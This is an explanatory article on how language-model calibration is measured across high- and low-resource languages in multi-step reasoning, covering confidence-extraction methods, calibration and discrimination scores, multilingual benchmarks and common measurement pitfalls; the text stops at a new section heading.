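# Calibration of language models across languages in multi-step reasoning

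## Confidence, languages and reasoning steps: the basic ideas

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to answer questions. A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. The model can state this probability, or a researcher can extract it from the model. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

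People and software use a model's confidence to decide which of its answers to accept and which to check. Most research on the subject has used English, and Grimbly (2026) notes in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* that there is less evidence across languages. Confidence is also harder to judge when a question takes several steps to solve.

### How a probability becomes a confidence

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

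For a multiple-choice question, the whole answer can be a single letter. If the model gives B a probability of 70% and splits the rest among A, C and D, it answers B with 70% confidence. Grimbly uses this method, rescaling the probabilities of the option letters so that they add up to one.

Confidence is harder to measure on open questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of France. It might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one wording understates its confidence that the answer is Paris. Researchers can instead draw many answers from the model, group them by meaning and use the share in the largest group as the confidence. If 40 answers out of 50 name Paris, the confidence is 80%. A simpler approach is to ask the model for a percentage, which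 researchers call verbalised confidence. This can differ from the underlying probabilities because the model generates the percentage as text.

The first and longest stage of a model's training gives a reason to expect these numbers to be informative. In this stage, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and its penalty is larger the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, moving some probability away from the answers it chose would lower the penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should already make such a simple improvement, so a model should tend towards calibration at the end of this stage.

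The argument has conditions, and several of them bear on multilingual reasoning:

- The model must be able to anticipate which answers it is likely to give before it writes the first token. This is plausible for the capital of France and much less so for a long calculation.
- The training must reward accurate probabilities. Developers usually add a later stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred or correct responses instead, and nothing in the argument protects calibration there.
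- The questions must resemble a reasonable share of the training text. That is doubtful for a language with very few pages online.

### Calibration and discrimination

For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated at the 80% level if it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. If it rains on only 60% of those days, the forecaster is overconfident, meaning that confidence is higher than accuracy, and if it rains on 95%, the forecaster is underconfident, meaning that confidence is lower than accuracy.

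Calibration can differ from one confidence level to another. Bickel and Kim (2008) checked 14 months of The Weather Channel's rain forecasts for 42 places in the United States. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, while those below 30% and above 90% were not, a difference that a single average over all forecasts would have hidden.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every evening is calibrated, but people can't use the forecast to decide which days to carry an umbrella. The forecast lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Grimbly describes an equivalent language model that answers 30% of questions correctly and reports 30% confidence on every one.

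Forecasts can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain before every wet day and a 60% chance before every dry one. The forecasts separate wet days from dry days perfectly, but they are badly calibrated because it never rains after a forecast of 60%. A listener who noticed the pattern could still use the forecasts to tell with certainty whether it would rain.

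That translation is an example of a general rule. Zhu and Ebert, writing on how to verify weather forecasts, call calibration "reliability" and use "resolution" for a property close to discrimination. They explain that a statistical correction can in principle always restore reliability but cannot improve resolution. For a language model, this means that someone with enough questions whose answers are known can adjust confidence that is uniformly too high, but needs a better signal if the confidence fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

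Both properties are different from accuracy. If a model answers with 40% confidence in one language and is right 40% of the time, it is calibrated in that language. If it answers with 95% confidence in another language and is right 85% of the time, it is overconfident there, even though it is more accurate. Poor performance in a language is therefore not enough to determine whether the model is overconfident in it.

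### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a lot of text available for training models, and a low-resource language has little. Researchers often measure the amount with CulturaX, a public collection of web text that holds 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built it by merging two earlier collections and removing duplicates, low-quality pages and pages labeled with the wrong language.

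The range is so wide that a logarithmic scale is the practical way to show it. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, define a language's resource level as the base-10 logarithm of its CulturaX token count, so that each extra point means ten times as much text. English has a level of 12.45, Swahili 7.49 and Yoruba, a West African language, 4.63. The table lists these and other levels, calculated from the counts on Hugging Face's *CulturaX* page.

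| Language | Tokens in CulturaX | Resource level (log10) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.85 trillion | 12.45 |
| German | 357 billion | 11.55 |
| Chinese | 227 billion | 11.36 |
| Japanese | 108 billion | 11.03 |
| Turkish | 64 billion | 10.81 |
| Bengali | 9.6 billion | 9.98 |
| Icelandic | 2.4 billion | 9.37 |
| Afrikaans | 1.1 billion | 9.05 |
| Swahili | 31 million | 7.49 |
| Yoruba | 42,943 | 4.63 |

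English makes up 45% of the collection. English has about 93,000 times as much text as Swahili and 66 million times as much as Yoruba, which has only 192 documents.

These figures are only a proxy for the text models are trained on, because developers rarely disclose their training data and CulturaX counts only text that passed its filters. Other collections hold far more Yoruba. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a study of further training for African languages, lists about 90 million Yoruba tokens in FineWeb2, which would put the language near 8 on the same scale. FineWeb2 also has more Swahili, about 1.05 billion tokens. Swahili has about 700 times as much text as Yoruba in CulturaX but only about 12 times as much in FineWeb2, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the collection.

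There is also no agreed line between "high-resource" and "low-resource" languages. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found that research papers had applied "low-resource" or a similar label to 1,073 languages, with anything from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. Their index scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the text, models, tests and reference works available for each, and almost 74% score below 10. Most languages in multilingual tests are thus well supplied by world standards. Researchers also use the labels loosely. For example, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, place Bengali among the lower-resource languages in one paragraph and among the high-resource ones in the next.

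### Why several steps complicate confidence

Some questions require more than one fact to answer, such as whether a person born in the year the Berlin Wall fell could have voted in the 2004 US presidential election. A model might write that the Wall fell in 1989, that such a person was at most 15 at the election, that the voting age is 18, and that the answer is no. The intermediate steps are called a reasoning chain, or chain of thought. Many current models write a long one before every answer.

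A chain gives a mistake several places to enter. Take five steps, each 95% reliable, and suppose that the steps are independent and that one mistake anywhere spoils the answer. The chance that the answer is right is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

When each of five reasoning steps is 95% reliable, a confidence of 95% in the final answer is about 18 points too high. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) set out the general rule in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A chain of *t* steps, each with reliability *p*, succeeds with probability *p* to the power *t*. At 95% per step, a ten-step chain succeeds only 60% of the time.

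The same arithmetic magnifies differences between languages. If each step were 95% reliable in one language and 90% in another, a five-step answer would be right 77% of the time in the first and 59% in the second. The gap would grow from 5 points per step to 18 points in the final answers. A model whose confidence was accurate in the first language would be badly overconfident in the second if it kept the same confidence there.

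In practice, however, steps are not independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of long step-by-step tasks, reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's earlier output and found that the model then made more mistakes, although models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

If average step reliability stays at 95%, clustering of this kind raises the chance that a five-step answer is right above the 77% given by the simple product. If all the mistakes fell in the same 5% of chains, the answer would be right 95% of the time. If no two mistakes fell in the same chain, 25% of chains would contain one, and the answer would be right only 75% of the time. The true figure could therefore lie anywhere from 75% to 95%, and 77% is near the bottom of that range.

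A later step in a chain of reasoning can repair an earlier mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which deals with locating faulty steps, treats this as an exception to the rule that a chain is correct only if every step is correct. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether models recover from errors by inserting false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into their reasoning on mathematics problems. The models often reached the right answer anyway, sometimes without any visible correction in the chain. But they seldom recovered from their own mistakes. When the researchers left the reasoning alone, a wrong chain led to a right answer on fewer than 2% of questions. Recovery from an inserted error is therefore weak evidence that a model will correct its own.

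Token probabilities are also hard to read as confidence when the answer follows a chain of reasoning. Once the model has written that the person was 15 and the voting age is 18, "no" is by far the most likely next word, whether or not 1989 was the right year. The probability then mostly reflects how well the answer fits the reasoning above it. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) warns that the final tokens can show artificially high confidence for this reason, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Sampling several complete chains and comparing their answers avoids part of the problem, since each chain may reason differently, but it doesn't reveal a false belief that every chain repeats.

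### Robust or overconfident?

Many systems search for relevant documents and put the text into the prompt with the question, rather than relying on the model's memory. A closed-book answer is one the model gives from memory, before it is shown any evidence. External evidence is text in the prompt that supports or contradicts that answer.

Suppose the model's closed-book answer to the Berlin Wall question is no, and a document in the prompt then dates the fall of the Wall to 1984. Someone born that year would have been old enough to vote. The model can follow the document and switch to yes, or keep its first answer.

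Zhao and colleagues studied conflicts like this one in ten languages with a set of tests called CLEAR, published in January 2026. They suggested that high-resource languages support "more resilient (and potentially overconfident)" reasoning. The central question is whether a model that keeps its answer despite contradicting evidence is robust or overconfident.

When a model keeps its answer despite a document that contradicts it, how the user should respond depends on whether the model is robust or overconfident. If it is robust, the unchanged answer is a reason to doubt the document, and the user can reasonably keep the answer. If it is overconfident, the unchanged answer is only weak evidence against the document, so the user should discount the model's confidence and either give the document more weight or look for another source. A pharmacist who supplies a revised dosage table and still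 gets the old dose needs to know which case applies, but the answer looks the same in both.

It is similarly unclear why a model readily changes its answer when shown contradicting evidence, as it might in a language with little training text. It may have low confidence because its answers in that language are often wrong, in which case good documents will help. Or it may abandon correct answers whenever a passage contradicts them, in which case someone has to screen the documents first. One exchange is not enough to tell these cases apart. Researchers need to ask many questions with known answers in each language and compare the model's confidence with how often it was right before it saw any evidence.

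## How to measure calibration in several languages

To measure calibration, researchers choose questions, obtain a confidence figure for each answer, score the figures against the outcomes, and check for errors that can look like good or bad calibration. Their choices in these steps can change the measured calibration by more than the difference between two languages.

### Choosing the questions

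A comparison between languages is easiest to interpret when the questions are the same in every language. Otherwise, a model may look overconfident in Swahili only because the Swahili questions were harder.

Five multilingual tests show the main trade-offs. MGSM consists of 250 school maths problems that people translated from English into ten other languages. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) turns 248 of those problems into templates and fills each one with five sets of names and numbers. MMMLU is OpenAI's multilingual release of a large English collection of four-option exam questions. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) contains 25 questions from PISA, the OECD's international tests for 15-year-olds. *MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025) uses new questions that native speakers wrote in French, Spanish and Chinese, rather than translations from English.

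| Test | Questions per language | Languages | Origin of the wording | Do the questions need several steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 250 | 11 | Human translation | Yes |
| MGSM-Pro | 1,240 in each of six variants | 9 | Machine translation, checked by native speakers | Yes |
| MMMLU | About 14,000 | 15 | Professional translation | In some subjects |
| mmPISA-bench | 25 | 43 | Official translation, plus a machine version | Mainly in maths |
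| MultiNRC | 325 to 392 | 3 | Native speakers | Yes |

Questions in MGSM and MGSM-Pro take a series of calculations to answer. MultiNRC excludes questions that test only facts. One of its Spanish questions asks for flight dates to Cancún that cover the Candelaria holiday and two full weekends, so the model has to recall the date of the holiday and then work through a calendar.

The PISA questions vary more. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 79% of them right with reasoning switched off and 96% at its highest reasoning setting, so intermediate steps help. But it wrote about four times as much per maths question as per reading question.

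MMMLU needs the most care. Resck and colleagues used only eight of its subjects and separated formal logic and three kinds of mathematics from subjects such as world religions and clinical knowledge. In *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) had a large model judge which questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder English relative of MMMLU, needed complex reasoning. It picked about 90% of the engineering questions but only half of the philosophy questions.

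The mix of subjects also affects confidence. Sychev and colleagues tested whether the spread of a model's probability over possible next tokens separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Microsoft's Phi-4 model reached 73% in biology but only 55% in maths. A score for all of MMMLU is therefore weak evidence of how a model does on multi-step reasoning, and two languages are comparable only if their questions cover the same subjects in the same proportions.

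#### Translation

Machine translation can be good enough for translating test questions. Sapenov and Savelka tested the same models on official PISA translations and Google Translate versions, and found no loss of accuracy with the latter. At its highest reasoning setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.6% right on the official versions and 97.4% on the machine versions. However, their 43 languages include neither Swahili nor Yoruba, so the result may not hold for languages that translation systems handle badly.

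Professional translation can also go wrong. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) checked 24 MMMLU questions in each of six languages and found major defects in 38 of the 144 versions. English had two, while Chinese and Hindi had the most, with ten each. In some answer options, fractions had turned into dates. A model that works out the right fraction can't find it among such options, so its accuracy falls. Its confidence may not fall too, so the bad translation can make the model look overconfident.

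The MMMLU versions also share no question numbers, so Yeom and colleagues matched questions by row. They had to drop high-school world history because its rows did not line up with the English ones.

Maths problems seem to survive translation better than other questions. In *MLINGCONF*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to translate four English tests into Japanese, Chinese, French and Thai. They compared the five versions of each question in pairs and discarded any question with more than two mismatches. This removed 1 of 1,319 maths problems but 762 of 2,000 trivia questions. The drawback of this filter is that it keeps only questions that are easy to translate.

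#### Number and difficulty

A test needs enough questions to give a stable accuracy figure. When a model gets about half of its answers right, the 95% margin of error is 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 questions, 6 points with 250 and 20 points with 25. Sapenov and Savelka ran every question five times, which shows how much a model's answers vary but does not make up for having only 25 questions. A researcher can't detect a 5-point difference between confidence and accuracy with the 25 questions in mmPISA-bench and would struggle to do so with the 250 in MGSM.

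The test must also be hard enough for models to make mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 98% of the original MGSM problems in English. That leaves each model with five wrong answers out of 248, too few to show whether it is less confident when it is wrong. On the PISA questions, Claude Opus 4.5 got every English answer right at its highest setting, so there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

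MGSM-Pro eases this problem by putting new numbers in the same questions. Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell to 94.4% in English, or about 70 errors in 1,240 attempts, and to 70.6% in Twi, a language of Ghana. GPT-4.1's accuracy in English fell from 96.4% to 81.5%. Its training data may have included the original questions, or the new numbers may have made the arithmetic harder. If the training data did include them, the original test would overstate GPT-4.1's accuracy on new questions and hide some of its overconfidence.

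MultiNRC is far from saturated (the best model tested scored 49%) because Fabbri and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five leading models got it wrong. But this selection distorts measured calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 20 wrong. If researchers keep only those 20 questions, the model's accuracy is 0% but its confidence is still 80%. MultiNRC's rule is milder, since no particular model had to fail, but it also biases the measurement towards overconfidence.

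The questions in MultiNRC also differ between its French, Spanish and Chinese sets. Fabbri and colleagues made English versions of 580 of the 1,055 questions, leaving out the wordplay and grammar puzzles because they don't work in translation. Researchers can therefore compare each language with English on the translated questions, but they can't compare French with Chinese.

### Obtaining a confidence figure

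Researchers commonly use five methods to get a confidence figure from a model.

| Method | Where the figure comes from | Cost per question | Needs token probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Average probability of the tokens in the answer | One answer | Yes |
| Margin | Average lead of the most probable token over the next one | One answer | Yes |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | One answer and a short follow-up | Yes |
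| Stated confidence | A number or phrase that the model writes | One answer, slightly longer | No |
| Agreement | Share of repeated answers that match the most common one | Often ten answers or more | No |

The last column matters because the most advanced commercial models often do not provide token probabilities, as Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) note in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. For such closed models, researchers usually have to rely on stated confidence or agreement.

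#### Perplexity and margin

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, calculate the perplexity figure as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. (Strictly speaking, perplexity is the inverse of this number.) For an answer of *n* tokens it is

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the confidence is its cube root, 0.71. Taking the root keeps long answers from getting tiny values just for being long. However, the confidence is not the probability that the answer is right. In a written solution, many tokens are ordinary words or numbers copied from the question, and these raise the confidence whether or not the calculation is correct.

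The number of tokens per word distorts the figure further. Grimbly notes that models split African languages into more tokens than English for the same text. Suppose a word has a probability of 64% in two languages. If the word is one token in the first language, its confidence is 64%. If it is two tokens in the second language, the opening token might have a probability of 64% and the other nearly 100%, because the beginning of the word makes the rest predictable. The geometric mean is then 80%, and with four tokens it would be 89%. The model appears more confident in the second language only because the word is split into more tokens.

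The margin is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely, averaged over the answer. It has the same problem with split words, and it is on the wrong scale for calibration. If a model gives one option 75% and the only other option 25%, and it is right 75% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated. Its margin is 50%, so a researcher who treated the margin as a confidence would conclude the model was underconfident by 25 points. Margins can help rank answers, but researchers need to convert them before comparing them with accuracy.

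Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties because the answer can be a single letter. But models may favour a letter because of its position, so Grimbly asks each four-option question four times so that every option appears in every position.

Researchers also score such questions in different ways. Zhou and colleagues compared three of them on LLaMA3, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters. They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. In English, ECE was 4.6% when they used the probabilities of the letters, 6.7% when the model wrote out its choice, and 20.1% when they used the probability of each option's full text. The last two figures come from a smaller sample of 200 questions, but the spread is too wide to compare studies without checking which procedure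 each one used.

#### Asking the model to judge its answer

To obtain P(True), researchers show the model the question and its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of the word "True". If the model's raw scores for "True" and "False" are *t* and *f*, then

P(True) = e^t / (e^t + e^f).

The language of the follow-up question used to measure confidence can also affect the result. Yeom and colleagues varied this language while keeping the answers fixed, using ten small open models and six languages. Accuracy therefore could not change, but ECE differed by up to 4 percentage points depending on the language of the follow-up question. One correct French answer got a confidence of 100% when the follow-up question was in English or French and below 0.1% when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

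Translating the labels also causes problems. "True" and "False" were single tokens for all ten models, but in French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, at least one of the two words took several tokens for most of the models. Reading only the first token would then have measured only the beginning of the word. Yeom and colleagues therefore kept the English labels throughout, which they say may have contributed to the differences between instruction languages.

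#### Stated confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence takes little compute and works on any model that follows instructions. Zhou and colleagues asked LLaMA3 how confident it was on a scale of 1 to 9 and averaged the nine digits, weighted by their probabilities. With a closed model, researchers use the number the model writes. Grimbly asks for an answer and a percentage in a separate prompt, so that answer can differ from the one the model gives when asked for a letter alone. Researchers therefore have to pair each confidence figure with the answer from the same prompt.

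A model may also state almost the same confidence every time, which does little to help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Grimbly cites earlier work in which this happened in low-resource languages.

Phrases such as "probably" are more natural than percentages, but speakers of different languages interpret them differently. Terranova and colleagues asked seven to ten people per language to judge how confident a model sounded. Japanese readers gave lower figures to phrases of high certainty than readers of the other six languages did, and Italian and Hindi readers gave higher figures to the most doubtful phrases. Researchers who convert phrases into percentages need a separate conversion for each language.

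#### Agreement among repeated answers

Agreement, the method from the Paris example, uses the share of matching answers as the confidence. It is convenient for school maths because final numbers are easy to compare across languages.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of agreement. If a model gives a certain answer 70% of the time, that answer's share in ten samples will typically be off by 10 to 15 percentage points. More samples reduce the error but cost more, especially when each one contains a full reasoning chain or the language takes more tokens. Sapenov and Savelka found that the languages that cost more to process tended to have lower accuracy, so measuring agreement is often most expensive in the languages where a warning about wrong answers is most useful.

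#### How much the method matters

Different methods of measuring a model's confidence can give very different calibration errors for the same answers. LLaMA3 solved 14% of the Bengali problems that Zhou and colleagues took from MGSM. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on these problems was 73% by perplexity, 71% by margin, 30% by stated confidence and 12% by P(True).

The last figure does not make P(True) the best of the four. Its ECE was about 10% to 17% in every language, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that its probabilities mostly reflected the English wording of the follow-up question.

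No method consistently gives the lowest calibration error across models. Xue and colleagues averaged ECE over five languages and four tests. For GPT-3.5, it was 29% with stated confidence and 35% with token probability. For Llama-3.1, it was 36% with stated confidence and 28% with token probability. Terranova and colleagues found token probability best and numerically stated confidence worst on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. If a study uses only one method, readers can't tell whether its result is due to the language or the method.

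#### Where in the chain to read it

When a model reasons before it answers, when researchers measure its confidence matters as much as how they measure it. Grimbly measures the probability of the option letter before any reasoning, as Zhou and colleagues do in their main MMMLU results. This captures the model's confidence in its immediate answer and may not apply to the answer it would reach after several steps.

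Resck and colleagues instead measured the probability of the answer letter at the end of the chain. In English it averaged 99%, although only 67% of the answers were correct, because the reasoning had already determined the letter by then. The probability of the whole chain, by contrast, is too low, because a correct solution can be worded in many ways. If each of 300 tokens has a probability of 98%, the product is about 0.2%. Resck and colleagues therefore used averages over the chain, which have the same weaknesses as the perplexity figure.

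For multi-step problems, agreement among complete chains is easier to defend as a measure of confidence, because the reasoning may differ from chain to chain. If the budget allows only one chain, researchers can ask for a stated confidence or P(True) after it, provided that they report doing so and use the same prompt and timing in every language.

### Scoring the figures

Once every answer has a confidence and a mark of right or wrong, researchers can calculate four scores that measure different things. The simplest is the signed gap:

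signed gap = mean confidence − accuracy.

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, so readers have to check what a positive gap means in each paper.

For ECE, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group, ignore its sign, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

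ECE = sum over groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |mean confidence − accuracy|.

The invented example below has 100 answers in each of three languages. The model reports the same confidences in each language, and only the number of correct answers differs.

| Confidence | Answers | Right in language A | Right in language B | Right in language C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 15 (75%) | 15 (75%) |
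| 70% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 24 (80%) | 21 (70%) |
| 90% | 50 | 38 (76%) | 47 (94%) | 40 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 66 | 86 | 76 |

In language A, the gaps are 0, 10 and 14 points. The groups hold 20%, 30% and 50% of the answers, so

ECE = 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 10 points.

In language B, the gaps are 25, 10 and 4 points, which gives an ECE of 0.2 × 25 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 10 points. Mean confidence is 76% in both languages, but accuracy is 66% in A and 86% in B, so the model is overconfident by 10 points in A and underconfident by 10 points in B, even though the ECE is the same in both.

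Language C also has an ECE of 10 points. In this language, the model is underconfident when it reports 50% and overconfident when it reports 90%. These errors cancel, so the signed gap is zero. The signed gap is never larger in size than the ECE calculated from the same answers. When the two are equal in size, every miscalibrated group errs in the same direction.

Averaging over models can hide errors in the same way. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compares 25 models and reports that confidence in English exceeded accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. Individual models ranged from 6.4 points underconfident to 5.7 points overconfident.

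The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)².

In the Brier score, a right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong answer given with the same confidence adds 0.81, so lower scores are better. The score improves with both calibration and discrimination, but it also depends on accuracy, which makes it hard to compare between languages where accuracy differs.

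AUROC measures discrimination alone. Researchers pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right answer has the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs.

In language A, 66 right and 34 wrong answers make 2,244 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,016 pairs and the two tie in 772. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,016 + 386) ÷ 2,244, or 62%. Halving every confidence would harm the model's calibration but leave AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers.

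| Score | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | +10 points | −10 points | 0 |
| ECE | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Brier score | 0.226 | 0.130 | 0.198 |
| AUROC | 62% | 68% | 55% |

### Checking for false readings

#### Low error at chance accuracy

Two rows from Zhou and colleagues' results show that ECE can mislead without the other scores. Both are for LLaMA3, tested on 1,000 four-option MMMLU questions per language, where random guessing gets 25% right.

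| Score | Yoruba | English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 27.4% | 61.2% |
| Mean confidence | 29.4% | 58.8% |
| Signed gap | +2.0 points | −2.4 points |
| ECE | 8.2% | 4.6% |
| Brier score | 0.194 | 0.176 |
| AUROC | 58% | 80% |

Yoruba has the second-best ECE of the 15 languages in the study, after English, but the model's accuracy in Yoruba is only 27.4%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error runs from about 24.6% to 30.2%, which includes 25%. The ECE is good because the model's confidence is low on nearly every question, which matches its low accuracy.

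The low error does little to help a Yoruba speaker decide which answers to accept. LLaMA3's average confidence in Yoruba was 31.5% when it was right and 28.7% when it was wrong, compared with 68.0% and 44.2% in English.

LLaMA3's Brier scores in Yoruba (0.194) and English (0.176) are similar, but they differ more when compared with what a constant confidence would score. Reporting 27.4%, the model's accuracy in Yoruba, on every Yoruba question would give a Brier score of 0.199, almost the same as LLaMA3's. The same strategy in English would give 0.237, which is much worse than LLaMA3's score. The model's confidence was therefore informative about whether its answers were correct in English, but barely so in Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance.

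Another reason for caution about the Yoruba row is that its low confidence may partly reflect trouble with the format instead of doubt about the answer. Zhou and colleagues define confidence as the largest of four option probabilities that add up to 1, so it can't be below 25%. Yet their average confidence for Japanese is 24.0%. Some of the probability there seems to have gone to tokens other than the four letters, perhaps to other words that could begin the reply. If the same happened in Yoruba, rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 1 would change the ECE.

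#### Small samples and the choice of groups

ECE tends to come out too high in small samples because it ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so random errors add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model reports confidences near 50%, its accuracy in a group of 25 answers will differ from its confidence by about 8 points on average. Its ECE on 250 questions in ten equal groups would therefore be about 8% by chance alone. With 1,000 questions, it would be about 4%. LLaMA3's 4.6% in English is therefore not far from what a perfectly calibrated model might score.

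The number of groups also matters. Zhou and colleagues recalculated the English figure with between 5 and 25 groups, and it rose from 3.2% to 6.1%. They used groups of equal width, such as all answers with confidence between 60% and 70%, which can leave some groups almost empty. Grimbly uses 15 groups with the same number of answers in each, which avoids tiny groups but may combine answers with quite different confidences. Either method can work if every language is treated the same way.

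A bootstrap interval shows how much a score depends on the particular questions. Researchers draw 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They do this thousands of times and report the range of the middle 95% of results. Zhou and colleagues obtained an interval of 3.9% to 8.8% for LLaMA3's English ECE. The original 4.6% is near the bottom of that range, as expected if resampling adds noise and noise raises ECE.

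The resampling has to keep related answers together. Grimbly draws whole questions, because the same question appears in several languages and option orders, and treating these as independent would make the interval too narrow. The five versions of each MGSM-Pro problem should be drawn together for the same reason.

#### Unusable outputs

Models sometimes fail to produce an answer that a program can read. In experiments by Resck and colleagues, the share of outputs with both a reasoning chain and a final answer in the required format fell from 97% in English to 35% in Yoruba. Scoring only the valid outputs compares nearly all the English answers with about a third of the Yoruba ones, and the missing answers are unlikely to be a random sample.

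The treatment of invalid outputs changes the result substantially. Accuracy among valid answers was 67% in English and 31% in Yoruba. If invalid outputs count as wrong, accuracy falls to 65% in English and 11% in Yoruba. Calibration has no equally simple fix, because without an answer there is no confidence in that answer to measure. The safest course is to report the share of valid outputs in each language next to every calibration score.

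Pooling several models makes the problem worse. All four models in the study produced valid outputs at least 90% of the time in English. In Yoruba, the rates were 69% for Qwen, 53% for Gemma, 13% for Llama and 4% for Aya, so Qwen and Gemma supplied almost nine-tenths of the valid answers. A pooled comparison of English and Yoruba would therefore partly reflect the different mix of models. Resck and colleagues avoided this by averaging within each model and subject first.

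Length limits can cause the same kind of loss. Yeom and colleagues first let the Qwen3-8B model reason before answering but stopped it after 256 tokens, which cut off two-thirds of its responses mid-reasoning. They then reran the model with reasoning switched off. A fixed limit is likely to cut off more answers in languages that take more tokens, so researchers should set it high enough for the language that needs the most.

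#### Marking errors

Every calibration score depends on marking answers correctly. For multiple-choice questions and final numbers, a program can compare the answer with the key. For open answers, researchers often use another language model as a judge, and its mistakes may differ between languages.

Yeom and colleagues tested such a judge against human reviewers. On MMMLU, it accepted 66% of answers, while the reviewers accepted 38%. Its leniency would have shrunk the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 20 points to 4. On a set of open questions about particular countries and cultures, it matched the reviewers' overall acceptance rate for answers requested in English but was too strict for Hindi, where its rate was 14 points lower than theirs, in samples of about 50 answers each. An error of that size would make the model being tested look 14 points overconfident in Hindi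 even if it were perfectly calibrated.

The model may also answer in the wrong language. Only 61% of the answers the reviewers checked were in the language the prompt requested. A score labelled "Hindi" may therefore describe Hindi questions, Hindi answers or a mixture, and Yeom and colleagues recommend reporting the language the model used.

#### Equal questions, unequal difficulty

A test can be harder for a model in one language than in another even when the translation is perfect. If a model is worse at Yoruba than at English, the same questions are harder for it in Yoruba, and confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones less well on hard questions in any language. A lower AUROC in Yoruba than in English could therefore come from harder questions, from confidence that is less informative in Yoruba even at equal difficulty, or from both.

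Grimbly tries to separate these explanations by changing the English side of the comparison. One version starts with the hardest English questions and adds easier ones until English accuracy matches accuracy in the African languages. Another sorts the questions into ten bands by their difficulty in English and compares the languages within each band. A question's difficulty is its error rate among up to 5,226 other models.

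Removing right English answers at random would not have the same effect. It would lower accuracy but leave AUROC unchanged on average, because the confidences of the remaining right and wrong answers would be spread as before. The size of the gap depends on which questions remain, so Grimbly recommends reporting an adjusted figure next to the raw one and naming the English questions and the measure of difficulty used to calculate it.

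## How large the gap between languages is and which way it runs

Most researchers who compared languages found that models were better calibrated in English than in other languages. The size of the difference depends on the model, the test and how confidence is measured. On one set of multiple-choice questions, one model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 18.5 points higher in other languages than in English, while another's was 1.4 points lower. Some models are overconfident outside English, and others are underconfident.

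### Measurements from 2022 to 2024

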